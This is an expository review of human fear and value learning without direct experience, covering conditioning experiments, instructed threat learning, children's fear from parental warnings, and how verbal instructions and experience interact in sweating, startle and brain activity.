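# Learning Values from Words and Other People, Without Direct Experience

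## Learning what is good or bad without living through it

People learn what is harmful or worthwhile partly from their own experience and partly by watching others and believing what they say. Psychologists have studied learning from one's own experience most closely, largely through research on fear. But in early life, children learn much of this from other people. Skversky-Blocq, Haaker and Shechner (2021) point out in *Watch and Learn*, a review of how children learn about threats from those around them, that toddlers don't have to burn themselves to learn about fire. If a parent warns them away from the stovetop often enough, they become careful.

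Suppose a father tells his daughter, who has never touched a hot stove, that the stove burns. She may now expect pain if she touches it, tense up when she comes near it, walk around it, or tell her little brother that it is bad. These changes often occur together, but they don't have to. A child might repeat the warning word for word and still reach for the pan, or might keep her distance only because her father shouts.

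The value of a thing is how good or bad it is for a learner, as shown by what she expects, how her body responds, what she chooses or how she judges it. One of these can change without the others, so "she has learned that the stove is bad" is incomplete unless we also say which of them has changed.

The stove is a cue, a stimulus that comes to predict something else, and the burn is the outcome, the event that matters in itself. Research papers call them the conditioned stimulus and the unconditioned stimulus. Once the learner has connected the cue with the outcome, the cue triggers a conditioned response, such as a flinch at the sight of the stove.

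### The basic experiment

In direct threat learning, a person learns that a cue predicts harm by experiencing the two together. Because researchers cannot injure children to study this, they mostly work with adult volunteers, using simple shapes as cues and mild electric shocks as the harm. Procedures differ between laboratories, so Bach, Sporrer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 96 specialists to arrive at a common version, which they describe in *Consensus design of a calibration experiment for human fear conditioning*.

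The experimenter first attaches electrodes and sets the strength of the shock for each participant. Stemerding, Gerlicher and colleagues (2026) used a typical procedure in *Model‐Free and Model‐Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning*. They started at 1 milliampere and raised the current in steps of 2 to 4 until the participant found it clearly uncomfortable. If the participant rated the shock below 7 out of 10, the experimenters suggested going one step higher.

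In the consensus version, the participant then reads that shocks may or may not follow the shapes. Two shapes appear on a screen one at a time, twice each, without shocks, so that they become less novel. In the learning phase, each shape appears eight more times, in a mixed order, with pauses of 9 to 15 seconds. One shape is followed by a shock on six of its eight appearances (75%), 8 seconds after it appears. The other shape is never followed by a shock. In the last phase, called extinction, both shapes appear 20 times without shocks, and the participant can learn that the shocks have stopped.

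Researchers include the safe shape as a baseline, because a person expecting shocks will sweat slightly in response to almost anything. They subtract the response to the safe cue from the response to the threatening one and treat the difference as the measure of learning. The comparison is imperfect. Bach and colleagues note that participants may at first fear the safe cue too, because it resembles the threatening one, and only later learn that it signals safety.

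### What the measures can and cannot show

The most direct way to measure what people expect is to ask them. In *Measuring fear*, Constantinou, Purves and colleagues (2021) showed 73 young adults a small and a large orange circle, and followed one of the circles with a shock on 9 of its 12 appearances. While each circle was on the screen, participants rated how much they expected a shock, from 1 (certain that none would come) to 9 (certain that one would). By the last third of the learning phase, their ratings for the two circles differed by 6.6 points.

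An expectancy rating of this kind measures what someone believes will happen, but a person can be sure of a shock and take it calmly. Researchers therefore have to ask about feelings separately, as Raes, De Houwer and colleagues (2014) did in *Do CS-US Pairings Actually Matter?*, with one question about the shock participants expected and another about the fear they had felt when looking at the figure. The answers can differ widely. After seeing each circle 24 times without a shock, participants in Constantinou and colleagues' study had almost stopped expecting one, and their expectancy ratings for the two circles differed by only 0.14 points in the last third of that phase. Yet they still rated the once-dangerous circle about 3 points more negatively than the safe one, on another nine-point scale. The researchers had not asked about feelings just before extinction, so the dislike may have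 faded somewhat too, but it clearly outlasted the expectation. Answering questions repeatedly may also change how people learn, so Bach and colleagues leave ratings until the end.

Sweating can be measured without asking people any questions. The skin conductance response is a brief rise in sweating, which electrodes on the hand detect as a change in how well the skin conducts electricity. The changes are small. In the experiment reported in *Pavlovian threat learning shapes the kinematics of action* (2022), the average response was 0.59 microsiemens to the threatening cue and 0.23 to the safe one. This is the field's favourite bodily measure, and 90% of the specialists who answered that question for Bach and colleagues expected to use it. It measures arousal, which can come from surprise or pleasant excitement as well as from fear. It is also closely tied to belief, since in most studies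 that Constantinou and colleagues review, the response to the cue appears only in people who can report which cue the shock follows. The lack of a response is weak evidence that a person has not learned the connection, because they may have learned it without showing it in sweat.

The startle response, an eyeblink to a sudden loud noise, is better at telling bad from good. Stemerding and colleagues played a 104-decibel burst of noise through headphones for 40 milliseconds and measured the activity of the muscle below the eye. According to *Neuropsychobiology of fear-induced bradycardia in humans* (2024), the blink is larger in the presence of a threatening stimulus than a neutral or pleasant one, so many researchers treat it as a sign of how unpleasant the cue has become, and not only of what the person expects. But de Haan, van Well and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of acoustic startle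 probes on fear learning in humans*, point out that the bursts are themselves unpleasant and might affect the learning they are used to measure.

Avoidance is the measure closest to ordinary life. *A review on the effects of verbal instructions in human fear conditioning*, by Mertens, Boddez and colleagues, describes experiments in which children hesitated longer before touching a closed box if they believed it held an animal they had heard bad things about. In other studies, adults pressed a key to remove a threatening cue from the screen and escape what might follow. Such behaviour shows that people want to avoid the outcome, but it doesn't show how strongly unless avoiding it takes effort or sacrifice, and a key press takes almost none. It also doesn't show why they avoid it, since the girl who stays away from the stove may fear the burn or the scolding.

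### A rule for learning from outcomes

A short formula describes how repeated shocks build up an expectation. Psychologists know it as the Rescorla–Wagner rule:

new value = old value + learning rate × prediction error

The value here is an expected value, the learner's running estimate of the outcome that follows a cue. The prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected. The learning rate, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far one surprise moves the estimate. Yamamori and Robinson (2023), in *Computational perspectives on human fear and anxiety*, count a shock as −1, so that a more negative value means a worse expectation, and they use a starting learning rate of 0.3 in their example. With no shock counting as 0, three trials for a learner who begins with no expectation look like this:

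| Trial | Old value | Outcome | Prediction error | New value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | shock (−1) | −1 − 0 = −1 | 0 + 0.3 × (−1) = −0.30 |
| 2 | −0.30 | shock (−1) | −1 − (−0.30) = −0.70 | −0.30 + 0.3 × (−0.70) = −0.51 |
| 3 | −0.51 | no shock (0) | 0 − (−0.51) = +0.51 | −0.51 + 0.3 × 0.51 ≈ −0.36 |

The second shock moves the estimate less than the first because the learner already half expected it. On the third trial nothing happens, which is better than the learner expected, so the value rises towards zero. If shocks keep following 75% of the cue's appearances, the value eventually fluctuates around −0.75. Yamamori and Robinson report that the rule usually fits people better when the learning rate itself varies, rising after large surprises and falling as events become predictable. They also report that skin conductance follows the values these models calculate. The same arithmetic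 works for avoidance, but the value is attached to an action in a given situation (pressing the key when the circle appears) instead of to the cue alone.

This formula has no term for words, so even if the girl by the stove is warned, her learned value for the stove stays at zero until it burns her. But people who are told that a shock will follow a blue square respond to the square before they feel any shock, and an account of how they learn has to allow for that.

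Researchers usually allow for it by distinguishing two kinds of learning. A model-free learner stores a value for the cue, and only new outcomes can change it. A model-based learner works the value out from a picture of the situation (touching the stove leads to a burn, a burn hurts), and information alone can change that picture. If both are told that someone has disconnected the stove, the model-based learner relaxes at once, while the model-free learner has to touch it and find it cold, perhaps several times. To test for this difference, Stemerding and colleagues told participants that the coming shocks would be weak, then measured their responses the first time each cue appeared, before any weak shock had followed it. Skin conductance no longer differed between the threatening and the safe cue, but startle still did. In another experiment, they removed the shock electrodes and told participants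 so, and the difference in startle disappeared as well. Startle therefore seems to reflect both kinds of learning, while skin conductance seems to reflect mainly the model-based kind.

### Three pathways to fear

Long before this modelling work, clinicians had their own reason to doubt that all fear comes from painful experience. People with severe anxieties do not always recall an episode that could have started them. In 1977 the psychologist Stanley Rachman proposed that there are three pathways to fear. A person can come to fear spiders through a direct bad experience with one, through observation of somebody else's panic, or through information, for instance that the bites of certain spiders kill. (Later writers have argued for a fourth source, a small stock of innate fears that need no lesson.)

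The early evidence came largely from questionnaires that asked people how their fears had begun, so it depended on memory. Withers (1994) examined this weakness in a master's thesis, *The Relationship of Conditioning Experiences to Strength of Fear, Anxiety Responses*. The thesis also examined Rachman's prediction that fears from direct experience differ from other fears in strength and in the pattern of response. This prediction matters more than the number of pathways, because if it is correct, a warning produces a different fear than direct experience does.

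Experiments avoid the memory problem because the researcher controls what each participant has felt, seen and heard. A participant can learn that a cue predicts harm by being told so (instructed threat learning) or by watching another individual, the demonstrator, suffer or show fear (observational threat learning). Researchers have not settled whether either produces the same inner state as direct experience. Mertens and colleagues note that warnings engage some of the same brain areas as direct learning. Bach and colleagues thought it quite possible that a warning creates the same kind of expectation as direct experience, but they did not want to presume it, so they limited their definition to expectations that people learn by direct experience.

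### Three meanings of "without direct experience"

The phrase covers situations that differ a good deal, and the stove helps to keep them apart.

- *No pairing.* The learner has never met the cue and the outcome together. A girl who once burned her hand on a hot cup hears that the stove burns too.
- *No outcome.* The learner has never had that outcome at all. The girl has never burned herself on anything.
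- *No capacity.* The learner cannot have such an outcome. A person born unable to feel pain hears that the stove burns. Language models, which take their evaluations from text, raise the question in this form.

When the girl lacks only the pairing, she already knows from her own hand how bad a burn is, and her father's warning only connects that badness to a new object. When she has never experienced the outcome, the warning must also convey how bad a burn is, and she has to estimate that from other pains she has felt. When she lacks the capacity for pain, she has no pains to base an estimate on.

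Laboratory work on warnings mostly concerns the no-pairing case, in which participants have felt the harm but have not experienced it following the cue. The phrase "without experience" can wrongly suggest that they have never felt the harm at all. Mertens and colleagues note that in most fear-conditioning studies, participants have already felt the shock or heard the loud noise while the experimenter set its strength. Experiments on instruction commonly do the same. Raes and colleagues, for example, first established how strong a shock each of their 32 students would tolerate, then delivered one while the student looked at a blank screen, and afterwards explained which figures a shock would follow. A participant who sweats at a figure that no shock has yet followed has learned the link from the instructions, but already knew from experience that the shock was unpleasant.

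Some experiments come closer to the no-outcome case. Stemerding and colleagues mention one by Costa and colleagues in which participants heard that a shock would follow a cue but never felt one during the study. In the closed-box experiments, children heard that an unfamiliar animal had long, sharp teeth and claws, and the procedure included no shock or bite. But most six-year-olds have been scratched, and most adults have had a jolt from a door handle, so participants could still draw on memories of related pain when they heard the warning.

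## Learning to fear something from a warning

In 1937, the psychologists Cook and Harris told people that an electric shock would follow a coloured light. The people sweated when the light came on, even though no shock had ever followed it. Mertens and colleagues trace research on instructed threat learning back to this experiment, and note that fear researchers paid the topic little attention until recently. Later studies found that warnings also strengthen the startle response, raise heart rate and change facial muscle activity.

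In a 1993 study described by Mertens and colleagues, Grillon and colleagues told participants that they might get a shock while one light was on (red for some, blue for others), but only in the last 10 of its 50 seconds. The other light was safe. A timer counted the seconds. Participants blinked harder at a sudden noise under the threatening light than under the safe one, and the difference was larger in anxious people.

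### From the sentence to the body

A warning works only if the listener understands a rule (a shock may come after this light), recognises the light when it appears, and applies the rule to it. Seeing the cue clearly may matter too. In an experiment by Olsson and Phelps, warned participants sweated at a threatening face when they could see it clearly, but not when another image masked it.

People can also infer a danger that nobody has told them about. In an experiment by Lovibond (2003), also described in Mertens and colleagues' review, participants read that a shock followed two cues shown together, A and B, and that it also followed another pair, C and D. They then read that no shock followed A alone. This implies that B caused the shock in the first pair, while C and D remain equally suspect. Participants expected a shock more strongly after B than after D, and sweated more in response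 to B, although the instructions had never singled it out as dangerous.

To find out how understanding a warning can make people sweat, researchers have looked mainly at the amygdala, a small structure deep inside each temporal lobe. The amygdala is central to how rats and people learn about threats from direct experience. In *Activation of the left amygdala to a cognitive representation of fear*, Phelps and colleagues (2001) tested whether it also responds to a threat that people know only from words. They told volunteers that one stimulus meant a shock might come and that another meant safety. Then they recorded brain activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The left amygdala responded more to the threatening stimulus than to the safe one, and its activity rose with the skin conductance response. The insula, a folded-in part of the cortex,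 was also active, and Phelps and colleagues proposed that it helps pass the verbally learned threat on to the amygdala.

A scan can show that the amygdala is active during a response, but to learn whether the response depends on it, researchers need to study people who have lost tissue in the area. In *A double dissociation in the affective modulation of startle in humans*, Funayama and colleagues (2001) studied patients who had had part of one temporal lobe surgically removed. They told the patients that a certain stimulus signalled a possible shock. Patients with surgery on the right side startled more strongly during that stimulus, as healthy people did, but patients with surgery on the left did not. Unpleasant pictures strengthened the startle response in the left-side patients but not in the right-side patients. Something unpleasant in front of the left-side patients could therefore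 still make them startle more strongly, but a warning could not. Funayama and colleagues link this to the left hemisphere's usual role in language. Because such surgery affects more than the amygdala, they relied on separate case studies to argue that the amygdala in particular was responsible.

Studies of direct threat learning in other patients support this. Kredlow, Fenster and colleagues (2021) report in *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing* that people with a damaged amygdala had weak skin conductance responses to a cue that came before a shock, but could say afterwards which cue it was. People with an intact amygdala and a damaged hippocampus, a neighbouring structure important for memory, had trouble identifying the cue. Damage to the amygdala can therefore weaken the bodily response to a cue while sparing the knowledge that it signals danger.

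Brain-scanning studies of warnings had produced a long list of regions that might be involved in judging a cue to be threatening, with little agreement between studies. Mechias, Etkin and Kalisch (2010), in *A meta-analysis of instructed fear studies*, combined the results and found that only one of their candidate regions turned up consistently, the front part of the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. They also combined studies in which people learned a threat directly, without instructions, and found activity somewhat further back. The two areas overlapped in the middle, which Mechias and colleagues suggest belongs to a core network that is active however a person learned the fear.

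This comparison involves a modest number of participants. Fullana, Harrison and colleagues (2015), in *Neural signatures of human fear conditioning*, count 162 in the ten studies with instructions and 198 in the fifteen without. In almost half of the studies, participants were also doing another mental task. Fullana and colleagues add that people warned before the scan already know the link, so the scanner mostly records them expressing a fear, while uninstructed people are still learning theirs. Some of the difference between the two sets of regions may come from this contrast between expressing and learning a fear, rather than from the source of the fear.

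Combined scans are also a poor way to study the amygdala. Kredlow and colleagues explain that after researchers smooth and average their images, details smaller than about 10 millimetres can't be reliably distinguished. The whole human amygdala has little more volume than a cube with 10-millimetre sides. Meta-analyses of threat learning have failed to find a change in the amygdala, even though the studies of patients show that it matters.

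### What a real shock adds

If a warning already produces fear, a shock that confirms it may not add much. Raes and colleagues set out to measure how much it adds. They needed two cues that came with the same warning, only one of which was ever followed by a shock. But participants who repeatedly saw the other cue without a shock would soon stop believing the warning.

Their solution was to use a placeholder for some of the shocks. The 32 participants saw three blue snowflake-like figures and read that a shock would sometimes follow two of them and would never follow the third. They then went through a training phase, supposedly to familiarise them with the procedure. The experimenters told them that a picture of a lightning bolt would replace some of the shocks in this phase, to spare them too many, and that real shocks would come in the test itself wherever the bolt had appeared. Each figure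 appeared nine times. Of the two figures named in the warning, one (the paired figure) was followed by a real shock three times, and the other (the warning-only figure) was followed by the lightning bolt three times. Because participants had an explanation for the missing shocks, they had no reason to doubt the warning.

The experimenters then announced that the test was starting and that all shocks would now be real, but they gave none. So throughout the test, participants had been given the same reason to fear both threatened figures but had felt a shock after only one.

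| Measure during the test | Paired figure against warning-only figure | Warning-only figure against safe figure |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation of a shock (rating) | No reliable difference | Higher |
| Skin conductance response | No reliable difference | Larger |
| Fear (rating) | Higher in the first third of the test, no reliable difference after that | Higher |

The warning alone raised all three measures, and the real shocks added some reported fear that soon faded. Participants probably weren't reporting this extra fear to please the experimenters, who had told them that both figures were equally dangerous. Raes and colleagues asked half the participants what they thought the study was about, and none guessed its real aim.

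When Raes and colleagues compared the measures directly, they found no reliable difference in how much the real shocks had added to each. The table therefore doesn't establish that experience changes what people feel without changing their expectations or sweating. With 32 participants, the study could detect medium effects but not small ones, so the shocks may have had a small effect on sweating too.

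The experiment may also have understated what experience adds. The lightning bolt may itself have been slightly unpleasant. Participants already reported more fear of the warning-only figure than of the safe one during training, when they knew that no shock could follow it. The participants who rated the credibility of the on-screen instructions gave them 8.5 out of 10 on average, and few everyday warnings are that believable. Participants also rated the shock as moderately unpleasant but not painful, and a worse one might have added more.

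The difference in reported fear between the warning-only figure and the safe figure was larger at the start of the test, when the real shocks were due to begin, than at the end of training. Participants had seen the figure beside the words "electrical shock" on a slide before training started. If seeing them together had been the only cause of the fear, announcing the test should have made no difference. Participants were therefore responding at least partly to what the instructions meant, which bears on the dispute over whether such learning consists of associations or beliefs.

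### How far a warning spreads

A father who warns his daughter about the stove wants her to be careful around other stoves too. Bublatzky and Schupp (2012) studied this kind of spread in an experiment described by Mertens and colleagues. They told participants that a shock would accompany one whole category of pictures, either the pleasant, the neutral or the unpleasant ones. Participants then looked at 20 pictures of each kind and never received a shock. The threat affected responses to all the pictures in the category, even when they were pleasant. It affected both how much participants expected a shock and their brain activity, measured with electrodes on the scalp.

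*Additive Effects of Threat-of-Shock and Picture Valence on Startle Reflex Modulation* reports that participants startled by a noise blinked less when they were looking at a pleasant picture than at a neutral or unpleasant one. The threat of a shock made them blink harder by a similar amount for all three kinds of picture, so it seems to have added to the picture's effect without cancelling it. With faces, a warning can matter more than the expression. In *Verbal instructions override the meaning of facial expressions*, researchers told participants that either angry or happy faces signalled a coming shock. Participants sweated more at the threatening faces than at the safe ones, and whether the threatening faces were angry or happy made no measurable difference.

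In the experiments above, the warning named the category. Bennett and colleagues (2015), whose work Mertens and colleagues also report, first created categories of unrelated things. They rewarded participants for matching certain sounds, nonsense words and nonsense figures until they treated each set as belonging together. Then they showed a member of one set alongside words such as "danger", "pain" and "hurt", and a member of another alongside words such as "safe" and "gentle". Participants came to dislike everything in the first set, to expect something unpleasant after any member of it, and to avoid its members more often. The effect extended to a new stimulus that looked like a member of the set. Similarly, a child who has learned that "hob", "range" and "cooker" are names for much the same thing may not need a separate warning about each.

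Warnings also work better for some things than for others. Mertens and colleagues report that people sweat more and give higher fear ratings when told that a shock will follow pictures of snakes and spiders than when told it will follow pictures of birds or butterflies. Parents' warnings can show the same pattern. *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition* (Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment by Reider and colleagues with 54 children of about five. Threatening words from a parent raised the children's reported fear of a snake or spider, but not of a lizard or turtle.

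A few words may be enough to make people fear snakes and spiders because evolution has prepared them to do so. It may also be that people hear about venomous bites from early childhood, and a new warning adds to many old ones. Experiments with familiar animals can't easily separate these explanations, because participants have already heard about snakes.

### Warnings given to children

The psychologist Andy Field and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing animals that the children in their studies didn't know, such as the quoll, a small Australian marsupial. Children heard that quolls are very dangerous and hunt other creatures in dark parts of the woods. In another version, the danger was a monster called Makis, who was 12 feet tall and had fangs "for eating children with". The children heard friendly or neutral descriptions of other animals. Since they had no earlier experience with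 any of them, the researchers could conclude that differences in how the children responded came from the descriptions.

The warnings affected children's behaviour and heart rate as well as what they said. Children of six to nine said they would be less happy to play with the threatening animal or be alone with it. They also hesitated at the closed box and placed a toy figure of themselves further from the animal in a toy animal park. When they sorted pictures and words in a computer task that infers liking from reaction times, their results suggested that they viewed the threatening animal more negatively than the friendly one. Field and Schorah (2007) found that children's hearts also beat faster. Nimphy and colleagues summarise earlier reviews in which some of these effects were still noticeable up to six months later.

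Field and Storksen-Coulson (2007) combined a warning with a bad experience. Some children heard threatening information about an animal, and some had a fright when something suddenly moved inside the box where the animal was supposed to be. Raes and colleagues report that the warning and the fright had similar effects on their own, and that the fright had a stronger effect on children who had first heard the warning. That goes beyond the brief rise in reported fear in Raes and colleagues' own experiment, perhaps because the children heard only that the animal was dangerous and not what it was about to do. They could then learn something new from the sudden movement, while an adult learns very little from a shock that an experimenter has already announced.

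A warning may also change what children learn next. According to Mertens and colleagues, Muris and co-workers gave children threatening, positive, neutral or no information about an unknown animal, then asked them what else they would like to hear about it and how often it went together with bad outcomes. Children who had heard threatening information showed more biased reasoning, such as favouring information that would confirm a suspicion. If a child mostly collects bad news about the quoll, one frightening story can lead to a lasting fear even if the child never encounters the animal.

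In ordinary life, such warnings often come from parents. Nimphy and colleagues combined ten experiments in which researchers told parents what to say to their children about something new. Children who heard threatening words were on average 1.26 standard deviations more afraid than those who heard neutral or positive ones, a large effect. The effect was smaller, at 0.70, in seven studies that related parents' everyday statements to their children's fears, and these studies are weaker evidence that the statements caused the fear. Some parents in both groups of studies also looked or acted anxious, so not all of the effect comes from words.

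### The objection that participants are playing along

When an adult tells a child that quolls are dangerous and then asks whether the child would like to play with one, the child can fairly easily tell which answer the adult expects. Adults in a laboratory get similar cues from their instructions. When participants behave the way they think the experimenter expects, psychologists call it a demand effect.

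Mertens and colleagues doubt that participants were just playing along in all of these studies, because some of the results are too intricate for participants to have guessed what was expected. Participants in Lovibond's experiment would have had to realise that the experimenter wanted more fear of B than of D, and those in Grillon and colleagues' study would have had to know that anxious people should blink harder than others. Mertens and colleagues also point out that the studies they reviewed measured behaviour or bodily responses, which are harder to produce on request than a rating.

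Bodily responses are harder to fake, but a wish to cooperate can still influence them. In 1967 Hill told half of his participants that the intelligent thing to do was to become conditioned, and the other half that it was not to. The first half sweated more at the tone that came before the shock. Lissek and colleagues (2007) promised people 50 dollars for controlling their emotions while the word "shock" or "safe" was on the screen, and the participants managed to strengthen or weaken even their startle response. Participants in both studies received real shocks, so neither study shows that someone could produce the whole effect of a warning at will. A person who wants to sweat at a blue square may have to imagine the shock vividly, which makes it hard to distinguish playing along from being afraid.

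It also matters which bodily response researchers measure. *Fear conditioning of SCR but not the startle reflex requires conscious discrimination* (Sevenster, Beckers and Kindt, 2014) used cues that were hard to tell apart, so only some participants worked out which cue the shock followed. The 16 who did so sweated more at the threatening cue, and the 18 who didn't showed no such difference. The startle response, which better indicates how unpleasant a cue has become, did not depend on this knowledge. Sweating at a cue after a warning is therefore good evidence that a person expects the shock and isn't just saying so.

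Some findings are difficult to explain as participants playing along with the experimenter. Mertens and colleagues report that Deltomme and colleagues (2017) found people were quicker to spot a dot on the side of the screen where a threatening cue had just been, which few participants would think to fake. In Funayama and colleagues' study, patients in both groups heard that the stimulus might bring a shock, and it is hard to see why only those with surgery on the right side would have wanted to please the experimenter.

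The objection is stronger for children. Nimphy and colleagues used children's own reports whenever a study included them, so their large average mainly describes what children say. Only one of the studies they reviewed, by Aktar and colleagues, also measured heart rate. Parents' warnings about a stranger raised children's reported fear, but not their heart rate or the fear observers could see. Field and Schorah, however, had found faster heartbeats after warnings about animals. Children's answers also do not always exaggerate their fear. In an experiment by Remmerswaal and colleagues, children whose mothers had given them threatening information about an animal took longer to put a hand into its box, although their answers on the fear questionnaire showed no reliable effect.

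## When a warning and experience disagree

People usually accept a first warning about a cue because they know nothing else about it. Someone who has already learned about the cue from experience may not respond so readily to what they are told. Suppose the girl has burned herself on the left-hand ring of the stove, while the right-hand ring has always been cold. Her father then tells her that the left ring has broken and the right one now works. She may believe him completely and still hesitate to touch the left ring.

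Researchers create this conflict in two ways. In instructed extinction, they use real shocks to teach participants that a cue is dangerous, then tell them that no more shocks will come. In instructed reversal, they tell participants that the dangerous cue is now safe and the safe cue is now dangerous. In both, the key measurement is the response when the cue first appears after the instruction, before any new shock. Mertens and colleagues trace reversal experiments to Wilson in 1968 and Grings and colleagues in 1973, who both found that participants' sweating switched to match the new instructions.

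### Swapping the two cues

Atlas, Doll and colleagues (2016), in *Instructed knowledge shapes feedback-driven aversive learning in striatum and orbitofrontal cortex*, compared people who were told in writing each time two cues swapped roles with people who had to discover it. The cues were photographs of two angry men, and the shock was unpleasant but not quite painful. In each of four 20-trial blocks, one face appeared twelve times and was followed by a shock on four of them, while the other appeared eight times and was never followed by a shock. The faces swapped roles between blocks, making three reversals. The instructed group read at the start how likely a shock was after each face, and read at each reversal that the faces had swapped. The uninstructed group saw only a cross on the screen at those moments.

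After each reversal, both faces appeared at least twice before the newly dangerous one was first paired with a shock. The instructed group's skin conductance responses switched before any shock had confirmed the instruction. The uninstructed group's responses also reversed, but more slowly and by less. Participants in both groups later estimated that there had been about three reversals, so the uninstructed group did recognize them.

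Not everyone sweated more at the dangerous face, and an instruction can't reverse a response that a person never showed. Atlas and colleagues therefore based their main analyses on "learners", people who responded more to the dangerous face on average in the second half of the first block. They kept recruiting until each group had 20 learners, which took 30 instructed and 38 uninstructed participants, not counting two whose data they excluded. The test for learners compared only four appearances of each face and didn't require a statistically reliable difference, so a few people may have qualified by chance. Results for the full sample were similar.

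The Rescorla–Wagner rule has no term for words, so Atlas and colleagues kept it for ordinary trials and added a step for the moment of instruction:

new value of cue A = ρ × old value of cue B + (1 − ρ) × old value of cue A

Exchanging A and B gives the new value of cue B. ρ (rho) sets how far an instruction swaps the two values. If ρ is 1, they swap completely, and if it is 0, the instruction has no effect. When Atlas and colleagues fitted the model to each group's skin conductance as a whole, ρ was 0.943 for the instructed group and 0 for the uninstructed group.

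Their model counts a shock as 1 and no shock as 0, so a higher value means a stronger expectation of a shock. Suppose that the dangerous face has reached a value of 0.30 and the safe face stands at 0.02. One instruction then changes them as follows:

| Cue | Old value | Calculation | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old danger cue | 0.30 | 0.943 × 0.02 + 0.057 × 0.30 | 0.036 |
| Old safe cue | 0.02 | 0.943 × 0.30 + 0.057 × 0.02 | 0.284 |

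Learning from experience is far slower. The uninstructed group's learning rate was 0.042, so each time the old danger cue appears without a shock, it loses 4.2% of its remaining value. At that rate, its value would take about 50 shock-free appearances to fall from 0.30 to 0.036. The cue appeared only eight times before the next reversal, which would lower its value to about 0.21.

The figure of 0.943 describes a group, and individuals varied a good deal. When Atlas and colleagues fitted the model to each person separately, ρ averaged 0.69 in the instructed group, with a standard deviation of 0.32. It averaged 0.10 in the uninstructed group, even though those people had received no instruction that could cause a swap. Some of the spread is therefore probably noise in the skin conductance measurements, but some instructed people may also have kept responding partly to the old arrangement.

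### What changed in the brain

Participants did the task in a brain scanner. In the uninstructed group, activity in the amygdala and the striatum rose with the model's expected value, which was higher when a shock was more likely. The striatum is a group of deep brain structures important for learning from rewards and punishments. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes above the eyes, was higher for the safe face.

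For the instructed group, Atlas and colleagues calculated two expected values for each trial: one that switched with the instructions, and one that a person learning only from the shocks would have held. They could take the second from the uninstructed group's results because both groups saw the same sequences of faces and shocks. Activity in parts of the striatum matched the instructed value better, but amygdala activity matched the shock-only value better, even though these participants knew about the reversals and their sweating had already switched.

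A second analysis, which didn't use the model, looked only at the period between each instruction and the next shock. Responses in the striatum and orbitofrontal cortex switched during this period, but part of the right amygdala continued to respond more to the face that had been dangerous before. This pattern was strongest in people whose sweating had changed least with the instructions.

Words can still affect the amygdala. Phelps and colleagues had found that it responded to a threat that people knew about only from a warning. Their volunteers had received no shocks, however, and Atlas and colleagues suggest that the amygdala may respond more readily to a warning when people have no experience to compare it with. They also suggest that an instruction might not change amygdala activity once shocks have begun because the amygdala may help track how reliable a cue's outcomes have been, and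 it may have to learn this from experience. That reliability affects how much a person learns from the next outcome.

The evidence from the scans is weaker than the evidence from sweating. With 20 learners per group, the study could easily miss a modest effect of instructions on the amygdala. A cluster within the right amygdala continued to respond to the old danger cue, but the response was not significant when the researchers averaged over the whole amygdala. The striatum's closer match with the instructed value also disappeared when they averaged over the whole striatum. The amygdala's closer match with the shock-only value is the firmest brain result because it held for the whole region and was stronger when they included all 30 instructed participants.

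The study also suggests how an instruction might reach the striatum, where instructions about rewards have similar effects. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region on the outer side of the frontal lobes, helps people keep rules in mind. Participants whose dorsolateral prefrontal cortex responded more strongly to the instructions showed larger switches in part of the striatum and in the orbitofrontal cortex. This result comes from an exploratory analysis with a looser statistical threshold, and a correlation cannot show that the frontal region caused the switch.

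### Changing the shock instead of the cue

Atlas and colleagues' instructions changed which face signalled a shock. Stemerding and colleagues instead changed the shock itself in their experiments on model-free and model-based learning. Their 131 participants first learned with real shocks that one of two shapes was dangerous. The shock became weak or impossible before the second phase, then strong or possible again before the third. Each shape appeared six times per phase, and the table gives the responses to each shape's first appearance in the second phase.

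| Change before the second phase | Skin conductance afterwards | Startle afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Participants read that shocks would be weak (40 people) | No difference between the cues | Still stronger for the threatening cue |
| The experimenter removed the shock electrodes without comment (39 people) | No reliable difference | Still stronger for the threatening cue |
| The experimenter removed the electrodes, and participants read that no shock could come (52 people) | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

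Some of these results are less clear than the table suggests. In the second experiment, skin conductance no longer differed reliably between the cues after the change, but the drop from the first phase wasn't reliable either. The same is true of startle in the third experiment. Participants in that experiment also still startled more at the noise when the threatening cue was on the screen than when no cue was, so some of the response may have remained.

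Doubt may explain why startle persisted in the second experiment but not the third, which differed only in what participants read. After the second experiment, participants rated their confidence that no shock could have come at 8.6 out of 10 on average. But many said in interviews that they had still half expected one, for example through the electrodes that measured their sweating. Stemerding and colleagues suggest that startle reflects how unpleasant the shock has been, and can persist as long as there is any chance of another. This would also fit the first experiment, in which shocks were still coming but were weaker. However, the researchers did not deliberately vary how certain participants were, and asked about it only afterwards.

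They also tested the idea of two kinds of learning with a model that gives each person a number, ω (omega), from 0 to 1. At 0, a person responds entirely according to stored, model-free values, and at 1, entirely according to model-based ones. If sweating mainly reflects model-based learning and startle reflects a mixture, ω should be clearly higher for sweating. The averages, 0.52 for sweating and 0.47 for startle, did not differ reliably.

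Differences between people may be larger than differences between the measures. When the researchers divided participants by their ω for startle, the 56 more model-based people showed an immediate drop on average once the shock had become weak or impossible, while the 72 more model-free people showed no such drop. The same division did not produce these two patterns for sweating, and the supposedly model-free group sweated less as the experiment went on.

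A simpler model did even better after adjusting for the number of parameters in each model. It assumed that responses change steadily from trial to trial and didn't distinguish between the dangerous and the safe cue. The comparison slightly favored this model, because the more complex one couldn't represent people getting used to the stimuli. Also, the two kinds of learning predict different responses only just after each change, so most trials couldn't help distinguish them. But this means the case for a difference between sweating and startle rests mainly on a person's first response to each cue, and single responses are noisy.

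### Experiments in which startle followed the words

Other experiments on startle have had mixed results on whether words can change it at once. In work by Sevenster and colleagues on instructed extinction, cited by Stemerding and colleagues, startle stayed high at first after participants were told that the shocks had ended, but it then faded faster than in people who hadn't been told. In an experiment by Costa and colleagues, startle reversed completely with new instructions. But no shock had ever followed the cues in that experiment, so the new instructions contradicted only earlier instructions.

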